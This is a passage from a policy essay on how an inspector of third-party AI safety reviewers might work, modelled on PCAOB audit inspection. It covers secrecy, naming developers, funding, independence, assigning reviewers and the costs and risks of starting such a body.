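Keeping an inspector's selections secret matters as much as making them random. KPMG used leaked inspection lists to improve its files, and Raji and colleagues cite a study in which patients rated 205 English hospitals as cleaner during inspection periods. An AI inspector should therefore not reveal which tests it will repeat until the reviewer has closed its file.

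Complaints can also help inspectors choose what to inspect. According to Raji and colleagues, complaints about a nursing home predicted how well it would do at its next inspection. But some groups complain less than others, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In AI, the most useful complaints would probably come from a developer's own staff. The California report would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may be freer to speak.

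### Naming the developer and reporting in time

The PCAOB hides the names of audited companies, which works because a large audit firm has hundreds or thousands of clients. There are only half a dozen leading AI developers, so a single detail such as a release date could identify one even if the report called it "Developer B". An inspector of AI safety reviewers would therefore have to name the developer or publish very little.

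Naming the developer in an inspection report would let customers and officials act on a finding, but it could also harm a developer whose model was safe and whose reviewer had done poor work. The inspector would need to state clearly whether it had found a danger or only a gap in the evidence. It should leave out details that could help an attacker, such as which safeguard nobody had tested, until the developer had fixed the problem.

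Naming the reviewer is easier to justify. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and they described inspection reports as an important part of how they judge their auditors, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. They found trends and comparisons with similar firms most helpful. But clients may exaggerate to a regulator how much they use its reports, and Lennox and Pittman found no sign that the PCAOB's early reports affected audit firms' market share.

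The PCAOB gives a firm at least 30 days to respond to a draft report. If an AI inspector waited that long before telling anyone about a problem, a dangerous model could stay in use for a month. The inspector could instead send a confidential notice to the developer and the responsible authority within days, and publish its judgement of the reviewer after the reviewer had replied. Some of these early warnings would be wrong, which is a reason to keep them confidential at first.

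### Funding and protection from dismissal

Thousands of companies pay the PCAOB's fee, so no single one has much influence over its income. If five AI developers shared an inspector's cost equally, the fee would have to be compulsory. Otherwise, any one of them could punish the inspector for a harsh finding by withholding a fifth of its budget.

The California report proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay their auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. A state could fund an inspector the same way. If developers spent $20 million a year on reviews, a 10% surcharge would raise $2 million. But the inspector's income would fall whenever developers bought fewer or cheaper reviews, which is when inspection would be most needed. A fee based on developers' revenue or computing power would avoid this problem.

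An overseer needs protection from the body that appoints and funds it, as well as from the industry. The SEC repeatedly replaced the PCAOB's members and then cut its budget. Drawing on their experience as members of the body that Meta set up to oversee its social media platforms, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that an overseer should control its own membership and have money that the company cannot take back.

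A board that chooses its own members is harder for a government or a company to capture, but also harder to correct if it becomes lazy or too friendly with reviewers. Fixed terms and a budget set for several years at a time would be a simpler safeguard than the multi-government board that Brundage and colleagues propose. The Supreme Court's 2010 decision on the PCAOB suggests that there are limits on how far Congress could protect members of a federal body from dismissal.

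### Who should choose the reviewer

An inspector can punish a reviewer for pleasing its client, but the reviewer will still have a reason to please it. The California report suggests considering a system in which state officials assign reviewers. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, would have companies and governments pay reviewers from a shared pool, and Anthropic has supported that idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

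In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl points out that reviewers assigned at random gain nothing from inventing better tests, which is how supporters of private review expect them to compete. But he also thinks that if developers choose their reviewers, the reviewers will compete on speed and price and do the minimum the rules require. On that view, random assignment would remove competition that was unlikely to improve safety anyway.

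Officials could keep some incentive by giving more assignments to reviewers whose findings held up when someone repeated their work. They would need to match reviewers to subjects, since a group that studies biological weapons may be unable to test a model's hacking skills. With only two or three qualified groups for some subjects, officials would have few to choose from at random. Assigned reviewers would also still rely on the developer for access, so officials would have to specify what the developer must provide.

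### The case for waiting, and the replies

An inspector would be expensive for the number of reviews it covered. If it employed 30 people at $400,000 each, including overheads, it would cost $12 million a year. With 20 reviews to inspect, that is $600,000 per review, as much as Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for a basic review itself. Leading developers could easily afford this, but the same money could pay for 20 more basic reviews.

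A shortage of experts would limit an AI inspectorate more than a shortage of money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most capable AI models. If there are 300, hiring 30 of them as inspectors would remove a tenth of the reviewers. In the example above, if that loss raised the reviewers' miss rate from 30% to 33%, inspecting one review in ten would lower it only to about 31%. The public would have been better protected if those 30 people had kept reviewing, unless inspection also made the remaining reviewers more careful.

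An inspectorate for AI safety reviewers could start much smaller and recruit elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues want to train academics for review work, and people with a background in auditing could check records and conflicts of interest. But if most inspectors were non-specialists, the inspectorate would be weak on technical questions. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX before two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues conclude that overseers without independent expertise can become "rubber stamps".

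Heavy penalties could make the shortage of reviewers worse. Reviewers have far less money than developers, and Brundage and colleagues fear that the risk of lawsuits will lead reviewers to turn down the most dangerous systems. Fines from an inspector would add to their financial risk. Auditing had enough firms to withstand the loss of some small ones after 2002, but AI review has too few organisations to lose several. An inspector could begin by requiring corrections and reserve penalties for dishonesty.

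Box-ticking is a more fundamental objection, because it could make reviews worse even with plenty of money and staff. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Griffith and colleagues reported that inspections had a similar effect on how auditors test estimates. In AI, a reviewer might repeat last year's approved tests on a model with new abilities.

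Restatements fell after PCAOB inspection findings, so the audit record does not show that box-ticking cancels out the benefits of inspection. But PCAOB inspectors work from settled standards, and an inspector of AI safety reviewers would be more tempted to count documents without them. The inspector could reduce this risk by asking each reviewer what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it had looked for that evidence.

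Scholl worries most that official approval will make unreliable reviews look reliable. Governments had certified the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings and could go to a more lenient agency if they disliked the one they got. Any penalties for the agencies came years later and were too small to threaten their survival. An AI reviewer with a state licence might likewise reassure the public while competing to please developers.

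His examples argue against relying on a licence and occasional penalties. Regular inspection could find poor work sooner, but it would help only if the inspector was willing to publish its findings and remove a reviewer that kept failing. Scholl notes that governments have been reluctant to let another large accounting firm collapse. They would probably be just as reluctant to lose an AI reviewer if only three groups could review the most powerful models.

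If a government waited for settled standards before inspecting reviewers, the public could also be falsely reassured, because developers already cite outside reviews and their customers cannot tell good ones from bad. The government would also lose early inspection findings that could help it write the standards. A small inspectorate could start with faults that can be identified without a detailed standard, such as tests that never took place, undisclosed payments, and conclusions that go beyond the evidence in the files.
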